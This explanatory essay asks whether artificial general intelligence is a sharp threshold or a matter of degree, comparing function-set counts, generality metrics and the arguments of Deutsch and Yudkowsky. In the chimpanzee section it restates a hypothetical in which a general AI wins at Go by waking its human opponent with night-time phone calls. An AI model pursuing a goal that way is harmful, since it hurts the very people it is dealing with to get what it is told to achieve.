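# Artificial General Intelligence: A Threshold or a Matter of Degree?

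## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that can handle most of the problems people solve by thinking, whereas a narrow system handles a single kind. Beyond that, definitions differ. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Other definitions require only that a machine equal or surpass people in intelligence. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* found little agreement among experts on which definition to use, even though some prominent computer scientists claim that AGI has already arrived. Fortune (2026) called the term "stubbornly amorphous".

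The question "Is this system AGI?" has a yes-or-no answer only if general intelligence is a threshold that a system either has or has not crossed. Researchers disagree about whether it is. If generality comes in degrees, as height does, it is better to ask how general a system is, and calling it AGI tells us little. To compare these views, we need a way to describe what a system can do, and we can do this precisely with the concept of a function from computer science.

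### Functions, tasks and machines

A function is a rule that assigns one output to each input. The plus key on a calculator computes a function that returns 42 when given 17 and 25. A calculator has a few dozen keys and so computes a few dozen functions, each for a great many inputs. A chess engine takes a position on the board and returns a move. It also accepts an enormous number of inputs, but they are all chess positions, which is why people call the engine narrow. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, takes text and returns text. Since the text can include an instruction, the same model can convert a temperature to Celsius or translate a menu. We can describe the model as computing a single huge function from text to text, or as computing many smaller functions, one for each instruction. Both descriptions are accurate, so the number of functions a system computes depends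 on how we divide them up.

Much of what people want from a machine, such as a letter of condolence, has no single right output. For such cases the broader notion of a task is more useful. A task is a situation to act in, plus a way of scoring the result. It allows partial success, as when a letter is kind but too long. A task with correct answers can also be described as a function.

A function is computable if some finite list of instructions, followed mechanically, produces the right output for every input after finitely many steps. Addition is computable. So is perfect chess, because the rules allow only finitely many games. Some functions are not computable; in 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop running. In the same work he described a universal machine, a single device that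 can imitate any other computing machine given its description. Ordinary computers have this property, called universality or Turing completeness, except that their memory is finite.

Very simple systems can be universal computers. Rule 110 is a row of cells, each black or white. Each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours, according to a table with eight entries. With a suitable starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation. One commenter on *A case for the least forgiving take on alignment*, an essay on the risks of advanced AI, cites it to show that the threshold of Turing completeness is extremely low, and says that this threshold is also the last one. It is the last because a universal machine can already compute everything that any computer can.

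With unlimited memory and time, a cheap phone and a supercomputer could compute exactly the same functions. They differ only under a resource budget, meaning the time, memory, data, energy and tools that a system may use. Perfect chess is computable, yet no existing machine could search through all the games. *General intelligence*, a reference article on AI alignment, gives a more extreme example. Someone picks a long random string and publishes its hash, a value that is easy to compute from the string but, if the method is secure, practically impossible to reverse. A tiny program that stores the string can output it immediately, but no general problem-solver that fits inside the physical universe could work it out from the hash.

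A system's function set is the collection of all functions it can compute under a stated budget. Anyone describing the set must also specify whether it includes functions the system could compute only after instruction or training. A laptop with no software installed can do almost nothing, but it can do an enormous amount once somebody programs it. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) list eight notions of generality used in machine learning. One of them draws the same distinction, between performing many predefined tasks and being trainable for any task. Others include the variety of a system's goals, the variety of data it accepts, and whether it is tested on material that was not in its training data.

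Whether a system counts as generally intelligent can depend on whether it is judged only by what it can do now or also by what it could come to do. *What is AGI?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes a hypothetical team that bundles the best narrow programs into one product. The resulting "Kludge AI" would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. MIRI denies that it would be generally intelligent, because it would not necessarily handle problems nobody had prepared it for, or apply what it had learned in one field to another. But a large enough bundle might still outdo many people in breadth if it were judged only by what it can do on the day of delivery.

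### Generality and capability

Generality is how wide a range of functions or tasks a system handles. Capability is how well it handles them, or how hard a problem it can solve. Everyday talk of intelligence doesn't distinguish the two, but a person or system can easily have much of one and little of the other. A savant may be able to name the weekday of any date in the last thousand years but unable to follow a recipe. A weak all-rounder might be a household assistant that can add up a bill, summarise a short letter, read a timetable and tell a cat from a dog, but fails at anything harder in each of these fields.

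Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, express this distinction as two numbers, capability and generality. They plot the share of problems an agent solves against the difficulty of the problems. Capability, written Ψ, is the area under that curve, while generality depends on its shape. If an agent solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it, the curve is a step, which they count as perfect generality wherever the step falls. To measure departures from the step, they multiply the success rate at each difficulty by that difficulty and add up the results to get M. The spread is S = √(2M − Ψ²), and generality is 1/S.

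If difficulty runs from 0 to 8, half the problems at every level fall within the savant's subject, and she solves all of those and no others, then her capability is 4 and M is 16. Her spread is √(32 − 16) = 4, so her generality is 1/4. The all-rounder solves every problem up to difficulty 2 and none above. Its capability is 2, half the savant's, and M is also 2, so its spread is zero and its generality is infinite, the highest the measure allows. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to test results from humans, other animals and AI systems, they also found individual cases in which capability and generality diverged, with some very specialised agents showing high capability.

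These numbers depend on how the evaluator chooses to grade difficulty and which problems they include. The savant's score of 1/4 depends on half the problems happening to suit her. On one set of test items in the study, the machines came out as more general than the humans, but that result is only weak evidence about machines and humans in general.

The common phrase "human-level AI" also blurs the distinction between generality and level of capability. *General intelligence* cautions against treating it as a synonym for AGI. Humans are the only known example of a mind with such broad abilities, so people tend to equate breadth with human performance, but a machine might have broad abilities and still be weaker overall than a person. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people vary too much in schooling, culture and access to tools for "human" to be a single standard, and that human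 competence is itself an adaptation to a rather narrow range of problems. Comparing a machine with specified people on specified tasks can roughly establish its level of capability, but it cannot explain what generality is.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland about the danger of a new arms race. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace people in almost any industrial or military operation. Such systems need not be conscious or resemble a brain. Gubrud expected AI to evolve through "varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence".

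His phrase did not catch on, and others arrived at it independently. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities. They thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so Goertzel asked friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence", and the book appeared under that title in 2005. Goertzel disliked the rival label at the time, "strong AI", partly because philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Its opposite, "weak AI", also seemed to him insulting to systems such as Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov.

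Deep Blue also helps explain the new term's appeal. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the term attracted researchers who thought the field had become absorbed in single tasks such as games and had lost sight of its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative. She says it split the field into people pursuing the real aim and people whose work on limited problems supposedly did not count, although some of that work later helped advance machine intelligence.

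The term "general" AI entered the language paired with "narrow" AI, so it invites a yes-or-no question about whether a system is general. Even schemes meant to be graded can keep this division. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed several levels of performance but only two categories for breadth, narrow and general. They did not say how many tasks separate the two. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the scheme on this point and proposed five levels of generality instead.

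Goertzel has always thought of generality as a matter of degree. He writes that no real system will ever be totally general, since each will be better at some kinds of problem than at others, but that some can be more general than others. His 2010 paper, *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, scores an agent by how well it achieves goals across many environments, giving some goals and environments more weight. This weighting is a task distribution, and the score can take any value on a scale. His informal definition, as MIRI quotes it, also includes a resource budget: "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments using limited computational resources".

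### Three claims about a threshold

Someone who says that AGI is a threshold may be making any of three claims. The boundary claim is that the word "AGI" either clearly applies or clearly does not apply to each possible system. The jump claim is that ability rises abruptly at some point as systems improve. The mechanism claim is that general intelligence depends on some inner process that a system either has completely or lacks. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false.

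A definition can create a boundary by itself. MIRI's collection of tests includes Goertzel's "robot college student", which counts a machine as an AGI when it enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree. Under this definition, a robot one course short of graduating would become an AGI by finishing that course, even if its software stayed the same and its abilities did not jump. MIRI's other tests, which include making coffee in a stranger's kitchen and being able to do economically important jobs, would put the boundary somewhere else.

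A system's performance can jump without any all-or-nothing change inside the system. Suppose a job has 100 steps and any mistake spoils the result. If a system gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it finishes the job in about 0.6 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent per step it succeeds in roughly 37 per cent of attempts, and at 99.9 per cent in about 90 per cent. The system goes from almost always failing to usually succeeding, although the reliability of each step has risen only gradually, by about five percentage points in total. The steep rise also doesn't establish an exact success rate at which "can do the job" becomes true.

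Universality is the remaining case. Imagine a calculator that can run a stored list of steps once, from top to bottom. Its maker adds one instruction, which sends the machine back to an earlier step whenever a result is not zero. Given unlimited memory, this addition makes the calculator universal, which is an all-or-nothing change in mechanism. But if it has only a few hundred bytes of memory and a minute to run, it can do little more than before, so its ability has not jumped. The change also doesn't affect the meaning of "AGI", because nobody would call the calculator generally intelligent.

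Public statements about AGI often bear on only one of the claims. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said in a 2024 interview that he no longer thinks of AGI as "a moment in time" and that people would probably not agree on the month or even the year it arrived. This is evidence against a sharp boundary in how people now use the word. But even if people never agree on a year, abilities could still leap and some hidden mechanism could still switch on.

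### Four positions

On the degree view, generality is a quantity, best measured by how large a set of functions a system can compute, and "AGI" marks no special point along it. On the threshold view, general intelligence has a real beginning, because there is a shared core of abilities that, once present, makes a system better at very many tasks at once. On the no-single-scale view, systems differ in too many separate respects for one number to rank them. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) expresses this view by treating intelligence as a space of many dimensions. On the convention view, AGI begins at a cut-off that people choose for some purpose. One such cut-off is the proficiency of a well-educated adult, which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

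## The case for measuring generality by the functions a system can compute

The degree view rests on an argument about function sets:

1. Under any stated resource budget, a system can compute some functions and not others.
2. The function sets of different systems differ in extent, so we can compare systems by comparing their sets.
3. No natural break separates the sets of narrow systems from the sets of general ones.
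4. Therefore "How general is this system?" has an answer, but "Is it AGI?" has none until somebody chooses a cut-off.

If the conclusion is right, people could disagree about whether AGI has arrived even when they agree about what each system can do. They do disagree about its arrival. In *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, the policy researcher Helen Toner notes that serious people announced that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

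Two commenters on the web forum LessWrong have said that AGI is a matter of degree, without giving the premises for that conclusion. One, replying to *AGI is Here*, an essay from early 2026, calls AGI "not really categorical or binary" and places it on a spectrum, or on several. The other, replying to *A case for the least forgiving take on alignment*, sees "no such binary intelligence property left for us to unlock". Neither commenter says what the spectrum measures. In the function-set argument, it measures the set of functions a system can compute, and a more extensive set makes the system more general.

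Turing proved that even a machine with unlimited time and memory cannot compute every function, so every system computes some functions and not others. It is harder to say which functions a given system can compute.

### What belongs in the set

Strictly speaking, a fixed program computes one function, which maps its whole input to its output. We can get a set of functions from it in three ways. We can sort the inputs into kinds and treat each kind as a separate task, as when we say that a phone recognises both faces and songs. We can hold part of the input constant, as an instruction, and vary the rest. Or we can train the program, which turns it into a different program that computes a different function.

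A small chip illustrates how much depends on this. It has four input wires, each carrying 0 or 1, and one output wire. Two of the inputs carry data. The other two act as a switch with four settings:

- AND returns 1 if both data wires carry 1.
- OR returns 1 if at least one does.
- XOR returns 1 if exactly one does.
- NAND returns 0 if both do, and 1 otherwise.

If we treat the switch as an instruction, the chip computes four functions of two inputs. If we treat all four wires as inputs, it computes one function of four inputs. If we instead hold the data wires constant and send data through the switch wires, it computes three functions, depending on the constants: the AND of the switch wires, their OR, or the opposite of the first switch wire. The same chip's set of functions therefore has four, one or three members, depending on which wires we treat as inputs.

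Training can reverse the ranking of two devices by generality. A threshold unit, the simplest kind of artificial neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and returns 1 if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose a unit with two inputs is delivered with both weights set to 1 and the threshold set to 2, so that it computes only AND. At that point the chip is more general, because it computes four functions and the unit computes one. But training can adjust the unit's weights and threshold so that it comes to compute 14 different functions, while the chip still has four. A buyer with a month to train the device should therefore rank the two differently from a buyer who needs to use it this afternoon.

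The same choice arises for people. In a LessWrong discussion of Toner's essay, one commenter asks when humans first became able to design rockets to the moon. The normal answer is the 1960s. One contrarian answer is the Stone Age, since people then had the necessary brains and only lacked the surroundings to bring out the ability. Another is that we still can't, because no single person shut in a room with a notepad could produce a working plan and carry it out alone. The answers differ in the time, tools and teaching they allow. The commenter regularly sees all three standards in discussions of AGI.

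Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI favour judging a system by what it could learn to do. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they advise: "don't ask how much something knows. Ask how much it learns." They reason that our distant ancestors had no skyscrapers or moon rockets, so evolution cannot have put the skill to build them into our genes. In their example, two people are new to a town. Alice memorises the routes from her house to the hardware store, the grocery and the office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on the routes she knows, but if the town has 20 destinations, Beth can work out any of the 380 trips between them.

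Yudkowsky and Soares also use this standard to compare game-playing programs. Deep Blue could play chess but not checkers. A variant of the algorithm behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, broke records at chess, and the same approach also excelled at Atari video games. They conclude that the newer algorithms are more general, though still unable to fetch milk from the store. The comparison holds for the learning algorithm, but each game needed its own training. A copy trained on chess was about as narrow as Deep Blue, because it could not play Go.

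A measure of generality that counts the functions a system could learn to compute must limit training as well as running time. Without a limit on training, all programmable computers would be equally general, because someone could eventually load any program onto any of them. The limit might be a number of examples, an amount of electricity or a week of a teacher's time.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with at least part of the argument, writing that generality "admits of degrees" but has no mature formal theory. They would call an intelligence more general if it can predict and steer events in a wider range of environments, but they concede that this is not a definition because they cannot quantify environments and challenges. Measuring generality by the set of functions a system can compute is one attempt to fill this gap, and the most obvious way to compare two such sets is to count their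 members.

### A case small enough to count

Counting functions works well when inputs and outputs are limited. A Boolean function takes inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 0 or 1. Two inputs have four combinations, and a function may return either value for each, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 functions. With *n* inputs there are 2ⁿ combinations and therefore 2 to the power 2ⁿ functions, or 256 for three inputs and 65,536 for four.

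A threshold unit with two inputs can compute all 16 functions except XOR and its opposite, which returns 1 when the inputs match. To see why it can't compute XOR, call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. The unit must return 0 when both inputs are 0, so *t* is greater than 0. It must return 1 when only one input is 1, so *a* and *b* must each be at least *t*, and their sum must be at least 2*t*. But it must return 0 when both inputs are 1, so *a* + *b* must be less than *t*. No numbers satisfy all these conditions, so no amount of training can make the unit compute XOR.

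For three inputs, we can find the total by grouping the functions by how many inputs affect the output. Two functions always return the same value. Six copy or reverse a single input. Another 24 depend on exactly two inputs, with eight for each of the three possible pairs. The remaining 72 depend on all three inputs. They include the majority vote, which returns 1 if at least two inputs are 1, and rules such as "the first input and at least one of the others". The total is 2 + 6 + 24 + 72 = 104. With four inputs, the same method gives 2 + 8 + 48 + 288 + 1,536 = 1,882.

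| Inputs | All Boolean functions | Functions a threshold unit can compute | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| 3 | 256 | 104 | 41% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 2.9% |

These figures support the idea that a set of functions has a definite extent, and they let us compare designs. If we feed the output of one two-input unit into a second unit, along with the original inputs, the pair can also compute XOR and its opposite, so it can compute all 16 functions. The pair is therefore more general than the single unit, and this result doesn't depend on our choice of words or purposes.

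It is harder to say whether a four-input unit is more general than a two-input unit. The four-input unit can compute 1,882 functions and the two-input unit only 14, but the 1,882 are a far smaller share of the functions that exist for that number of inputs. As units gain inputs, their generality rises if it is measured by the count and falls if it is measured by the share. The computer scientist Yann LeCun relies on the share when he argues that human intelligence is specialised.

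### Where counting breaks down

Ordinary programs accept inputs of any length, so their function sets can be infinite, and plain counting then fails. Take functions that accept a whole number and return a whole number. A constant function ignores its input and always returns the same number. There is one such function for 0, one for 1, one for 2 and so on. Now consider all the computable functions. Each has at least one program, and a program is a finite string of symbols, so we can arrange all the programs in a list, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. If we cross out programs that never finish on some input, and programs that repeat the function of an earlier one, what remains is a list of the computable functions: a function number 0, a function number 1, and so on. (No computer could do all the crossing out, but the list exists all the same.)

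We can therefore pair every constant function with exactly one computable function, with none left over in either set. Mathematicians call two infinite sets the same size when such a pairing exists. By this standard, a machine that can only repeat whatever number its owner chose is as general as a universal computer.

A resource budget makes the sets finite again, but the counts can still mislead. A label printer that can print any number from one to a trillion on request computes a trillion constant functions. A household assistant might do a thousand different jobs, none of which comes in a trillion versions, and the count would rank it far below the printer. One remedy is to weight some functions more than others, but then somebody has to justify the weights.

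Another remedy is to order systems by inclusion instead of assigning them numbers. A is more general than B only if A can do everything B can do and something more. A universal computer can compute every constant function and can also add, so it is more general than the machine that repeats a number, even though the two sets of functions are the same size. The household assistant is more general than the printer if it can also print numbers. This order doesn't require a judgment about how much each function is worth, because having one function never compensates for lacking another.

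The drawback is that many pairs of systems cannot be ranked. The chip described above can compute XOR. The trained threshold unit cannot, although it can compute ten or more functions that the chip can't. Neither set contains the other, so neither device is more general. Such cases become more common as the number of functions grows. If we toss a coin to decide whether each of ten functions goes into each of two sets, the chance that one set contains the other is about 11 per cent. With a hundred functions, it is less than one in a trillion. Real abilities overlap much more than these random sets do, since anything that can multiply can usually add. Real systems can therefore be ranked more often than this, but a single exception is still enough to prevent a ranking.

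People and Deep Blue are such an exception. If "beat the world champion at chess" is on the list of tasks, Deep Blue can do something that almost nobody else can, so the inclusion order does not rank the two, even though most of us would say without hesitation that a person is more general than a chess computer. Similarly, a new version of a language model that gains a thousand abilities and loses one is not more general than the old version under this order. We can then say only that a system is more general than some systems, less general than others, and not comparable with the rest.

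### Relative definitions

Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, adopt an order of this kind for learning systems. They observe that the set of tasks behind the word "generality" is usually undefined or infinite, which leaves definitions "vague, incomputable, or unquantifiable in degree". So they compare only two models at a time, on a chosen set of tasks. Model A is more general than model B if A performs above some threshold level, such as that of a minimally viable solution, on more of the tasks than B does, and at least matches B's performance on all the other tasks where B reaches the threshold. They offer no absolute measure, and they leave open whether generality across all possible tasks is well defined.

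The requirement to match B's performance makes this definition stricter than one based only on passing or failing. Suppose the chosen tasks are to play chess at club level, cook a meal and fill in a tax form. Someone who can do all three passes every task that Deep Blue passes, plus two more, so an inclusion order based on passing or failing ranks the person higher. Jiang and colleagues would also require the person to play chess as well as Deep Blue, which hardly anyone could, so the two remain unranked. If chess were removed from the list, the person would rank higher.

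By default, they take the relevant tasks to be those that people do, would do or would benefit from. This set changes over time, so a system can lose generality while its program stays the same. Their running example is a chat assistant that answers questions, buys products and hails cabs. If its makers train it once on a fixed dataset, it falls behind as new products and events appear. What it can learn also depends on what it encounters, so they treat the variety of the training data as the main limit on how general a model becomes.

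They then equate general intelligence with a system that keeps improving in relative generality, which they call an "increasingly general intelligence", and claim that it will eventually overtake any agent that does not keep improving. Steady improvement does not guarantee this. A robot could learn a new craft every year forever, forget nothing, and still never outrank Deep Blue in generality if it never learned chess. Jiang and colleagues assume that the system retains past solutions and explores indefinitely, but the claim also requires that its exploration eventually lead it to match everything its rival can do.

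Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, gives a shorter criterion, under which A is more adaptable than B if A completes a superset of the tasks B completes. We should take this to mean that A completes every task B does and at least one more. Bennett writes "adaptable" rather than "general", but he uses the idea to define AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such a system could plan and carry out useful experiments, learn cause and effect, and balance exploring against using what it already knows.

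Bennett also argues that software has no set of abilities by itself. He represents the software as *f*₁, the hardware that turns it into behaviour as *f*₂, and the environment in which the behaviour succeeds or fails as *f*₃. Success depends on *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)), so changing the hardware or the environment can change the result even if the software stays the same. A chess program that wins on a workstation may run out of time on a wristwatch. He calls crediting abilities to software alone "computational dualism", after Descartes's separation of mind and body. His tasks therefore include a body and surroundings as well as a goal.

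This amendment is compatible with the function-set argument, which already includes a resource budget. The amendment also brings efficiency into the comparison. Learning to sort mail from 50 examples is a different task from learning to sort it from five million, so a system that needs fewer examples, or less energy, can complete more tasks than one that needs more.

Bennett offers some experimental evidence that how much a rule permits affects learning. He looks for the "weakest" rule, the one that constrains behaviour least while still meeting the requirements, whereas machine-learning researchers have often assumed that the simplest rule that fits the data will predict best. In experiments on binary arithmetic, he reports, choosing weak rules improved the rate of correct generalisation by 110 to 500 per cent over choosing simple ones. The evidence is modest because the experiments cover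 one small domain and Bennett is testing his own method.

### Averages over many tasks

We can get a single number back by averaging. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose that evaluators ask how well a language model performs across many tasks instead of how intelligent it is. They define generality as expected performance, which is the sum of the model's scores on each task, between 0 and 1, weighted by the probability of meeting that task. In symbols, E_G(M) = 𝔼_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)], where f_M(t) is model M's score on task t and Q is the distribution of tasks.

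They argue that generality doesn't depend on two assumptions that often accompany it. "Stability" is the assumption that some fixed set of tasks will always represent what matters. "Realism" is the assumption that intelligence is a single inner capacity that produces success on all of them. To illustrate this, they imagine three engineers who build sports robots. The first optimises for handball, badminton and polo together and gets a flexible robot. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and the resulting robot fails at polo. The third tries to build in a general "athletic intelligence" and finds that no finite version of it can reconcile the demands of the three sports.

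The story shows that we can measure breadth without believing in an inner capacity. It is much weaker evidence that no such capacity exists, because Dhar and colleagues stipulate what happens to each robot. The first robot's flexible skill might even be the shared capacity the last engineer was looking for.

Their empirical evidence comes from comparing rankings of language models. Models that did better on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles widely used as an intelligence test, were not reliably better on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, or on practical jobs such as extracting names from text. This is a good reason not to treat a puzzle score as a measure of generality. It also complicates the proposed average, because if success on one task does little to predict success on another, the average does little to predict success on any particular task.

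Averages also hide the difference between a specialist and an all-rounder. If the three sports are equally likely, a robot that scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 has the same average, 0.6, as one that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0. Dhar and colleagues add that, of two systems with the same average, one might fail only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They therefore include a second measure, the reciprocal of the spread of success across levels of difficulty, and cite Hernández-Orallo and colleagues as its source.

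The formula they print, however, behaves differently from the original measure it is modeled on. They take the squared distance of each difficulty from the average difficulty of the system's successes, multiply it by the success rate at that difficulty, and sum the results to get the square of the spread. The savant from the previous section, who solves half the problems at every difficulty from 0 to 8, has a spread of about 4.6 and a generality of about 0.22. Someone who solves all the problems over the same range has a spread of about 6.5 and a generality of only 0.15. The savant therefore scores as more general than someone who can solve every problem she can and just as many more. Dividing by the total success rate, as one would for an ordinary variance, only produces a tie. In the original measure, the person who solves everything has a spread of zero and the highest possible generality.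 Any numerical score can be checked against the inclusion order, which it should never contradict in this way.

Their statistical argument for testing many tasks is sounder. Any test on a limited sample can misstate a model's true average error, and learning theory gives a limit on the likely size of the discrepancy. According to Dhar and colleagues, using *n* tasks instead of one shrinks that limit by a factor of about √*n*, so a hundred tasks would reduce it to about a tenth. The guarantee covers new tasks only if they come from the same distribution as the old ones, and it provides no basis for choosing that distribution.

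### Whether the sets have a natural break

Even a perfect way of comparing the sets of functions that systems can compute would not prove that there is no natural break between those sets. Universality, the ability to compute any computable function, is one such break, but even a system as simple as the cellular automaton Rule 110 is past it. Nearly all the differences we care about are between universal systems, and those differences come from their resource budgets.

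The chip's NAND setting provides a small example. With unlimited NAND gates, an engineer can build any Boolean function. With a limited number, the set of functions the engineer can build grows gradually as gates are added. For two inputs and no gates, the engineer can only pass one input straight through, which gives two functions. One gate raises the total to 5, two gates to 9, three to 13, four to 15, and five to all 16. Each set contains the one before it, and no step stands out as the beginning of generality.

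This pattern makes gradual growth plausible for systems in which only resources change. The function-set argument does not rule out a jump in systems that learn. If acquiring some component let a system compute a very large number of new functions at once, the sets would have a natural break. The commenter on *A case for the least forgiving take on alignment* fairly asks those who expect such a break what they would expect to observe if it did not exist.

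Function sets also make it easy to draw sharp lines. In the discussion under *AGI is Here*, another commenter insists that AGI is binary and that a system is "unambiguously narrow" if anyone can name a computer task that a typical person can do and it cannot. In terms of function sets, a system is AGI when its set contains everything a typical person can do at a computer. This boundary is precise once we have specified the typical person. Using Bennett's human scientist as the standard gives a different boundary. The argument can therefore show at most that the sets themselves do not favour one boundary over another, not that "Is it AGI?" lacks a yes-or-no answer under every definition.

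Under the commenter's test, a system that failed at one trivial task would remain narrow whatever else it could do. A reply in the same discussion predicts that in practice people would call a system AGI for most purposes even after finding a few unimportant things it couldn't do.

The choice of boundary matters more because AI systems do not improve in a fixed order. Their capabilities are "highly jagged", in Toner's phrase, with strengths and weaknesses that do not follow the human pattern, so a system can satisfy one definition of AGI years before it satisfies another. Toner points out that if AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, the various definitions might all have been met at about the same time. Each system would then have been able to compute every function that its predecessors and the simpler animals could.

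A machine can also have large effects without computing every function that any one person can. 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) compares AGI to the word processor, which transformed secretarial work without doing everything a 1960s secretary did. On this account, a machine would count as AGI once employers preferred it to hired workers for a broad enough range of jobs, and it would not need to have a scientific property called general intelligence.

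## The case for a real threshold

Function sets would have the natural break that the degree view denies if gaining a few abilities suddenly let a system do a vast number of new things. The physicist David Deutsch uses the history of number systems and computers to argue for such a break. Eliezer Yudkowsky infers a shared core of abilities from the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, claims that general intelligence is an algorithm that a mind either has or lacks.

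### Deutsch's jump to universality

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch observes that a system people improve gradually for practical purposes sometimes gains an enormous new range all at once. He calls this the jump to universality, and number systems are one of his main examples.

The simplest number system is a tally, with one mark for each sheep. Roman numerals save effort by giving larger values their own symbols, up to M for 1,000. Beyond that, a scribe has to tally Ms, and a million takes a thousand of them. A new symbol for a million would only postpone the problem, because some symbol would always be the largest. The decimal system has ten symbols, but the value of each depends on its position, so a 3 can mean three, thirty or three hundred. Because the same rule applies at every position, the ten symbols are enough to write every whole number.

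A very small change can cause the jump. Ancient Greek scribes used letters for the numbers up to 9,999 and wrote multiples of 10,000 by placing a numeral above the letter M. This took them as far as 99,999,999. If they had allowed the upper numeral to contain an M with its own numeral above it, they could have reached 999,999,999,999. Each further layer would have multiplied the range by another 10,000, with no limit. Archimedes came close to universality in *The Sand Reckoner*, but he stopped his system at a 1 followed by 80 quadrillion zeros. Deutsch thinks people have seldom sought universality for its own sake and have usually reached it while trying to solve a narrower problem.

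Deutsch finds the same pattern in writing and computing. A script with one sign per word needs a new sign for every new word, whereas an alphabet can spell words nobody has coined yet. Charles Babbage designed his Difference Engine to calculate mathematical tables, but his later Analytical Engine would have been a universal computer if he had built it. Deutsch adds that such jumps happen only in digital systems, because they can correct small errors at each step, while in analogue systems these errors accumulate.

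Deutsch believes that people have made a jump of this kind and are "universal explainers", able to explain anything that can be explained. A brain can carry out any computation given enough memory and time, and people can extend both with paper and computers. Only some other limit could stop people from ever understanding something that another kind of mind could, and Deutsch thinks there is no such limit. An AGI would therefore also be a universal explainer. It might think faster than people do, but people could in principle understand anything it could.

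The comparison with number systems is incomplete because nobody has a method for producing every explanation. We can prove that decimal notation is universal because dividing any whole number by ten repeatedly and recording the remainders gives its digits. A brain that can follow any program may still never come up with the right one, so Deutsch's claim about people needs more support than the universality of computation provides.

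Number systems also show that universality may bring no advantage when resources are scarce. With one symbol, the largest number is 1,000 in Roman numerals and 9 in decimal. With three symbols, the largest numbers are 3,000 and 999. Decimal overtakes only at four symbols, with 9,999 against 4,000, and at ten symbols its largest number is about a million times the Roman one. An observer who saw only short numerals would think the decimal system was worse, even though it is the universal one.

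### What humans have that chimpanzees lack

Yudkowsky starts by noting that humans can learn far more kinds of things than chimpanzees, though the two species share about 95 per cent of their DNA and human brains are only about three times as large. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct. Humans have neither instinct, but they can look at both structures and imagine a giant dam strengthened by a honeycomb inside.

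Humans are better than chimpanzees at building ships, forging metal, proving theorems and sending probes to Mars. Evolution cannot have prepared us for each of these separately, so it would be a remarkable coincidence for one species to be better at all of them if they had no mental work in common. Yudkowsky concludes that these activities share a good deal of mental work, and that humans have some set of abilities for doing it.

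Skills that look unrelated may depend on the same mental work. Captaining a ship and working at a forge both require plans made up of smaller plans, and both require people to correct their movements as they go, though an ancient Greek who knew nothing about the brain might think the two had nothing in common. If the cerebral cortex handles the planning and the cerebellum handles the corrections, then improving both would produce better captains, smiths and spear-fighters all at once. Yudkowsky says that this example greatly oversimplifies the real differences between the species.

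He also argues that people tend to underestimate how much different tasks have in common. Learning about the cortex and the cerebellum reveals connections between tasks that nobody could see before, and since we still understand the brain poorly, we should expect to find more. This is reasonable, but discoveries can also reveal differences between tasks. For example, neuroscientists have found brain regions that respond especially strongly to faces, which suggests that some abilities have their own mechanisms.

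A mind that can learn many fields can also combine them. AlphaGo tries to win at Go but considers only legal moves. Yudkowsky imagines a general AI with the same goal. It might learn that its opponent is a human, that humans play worse when they are tired, that a ringing phone wakes them, and that some internet services can place calls. It could then wake the opponent with calls the night before the match. The plan depends on all of these facts. Each new field is therefore worth more to a mind that already knows many others. Ten fields form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so the range of possible plans can grow much faster than the number of fields, even without any abrupt change.

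The comparison with chimpanzees is good evidence that human abilities have something in common, but weaker evidence for a threshold. Yudkowsky describes this common core as some unknown number of new algorithms, along with improved old ones, larger brains and other resources. Our ancestors could have acquired these one at a time, becoming a little more general with each.

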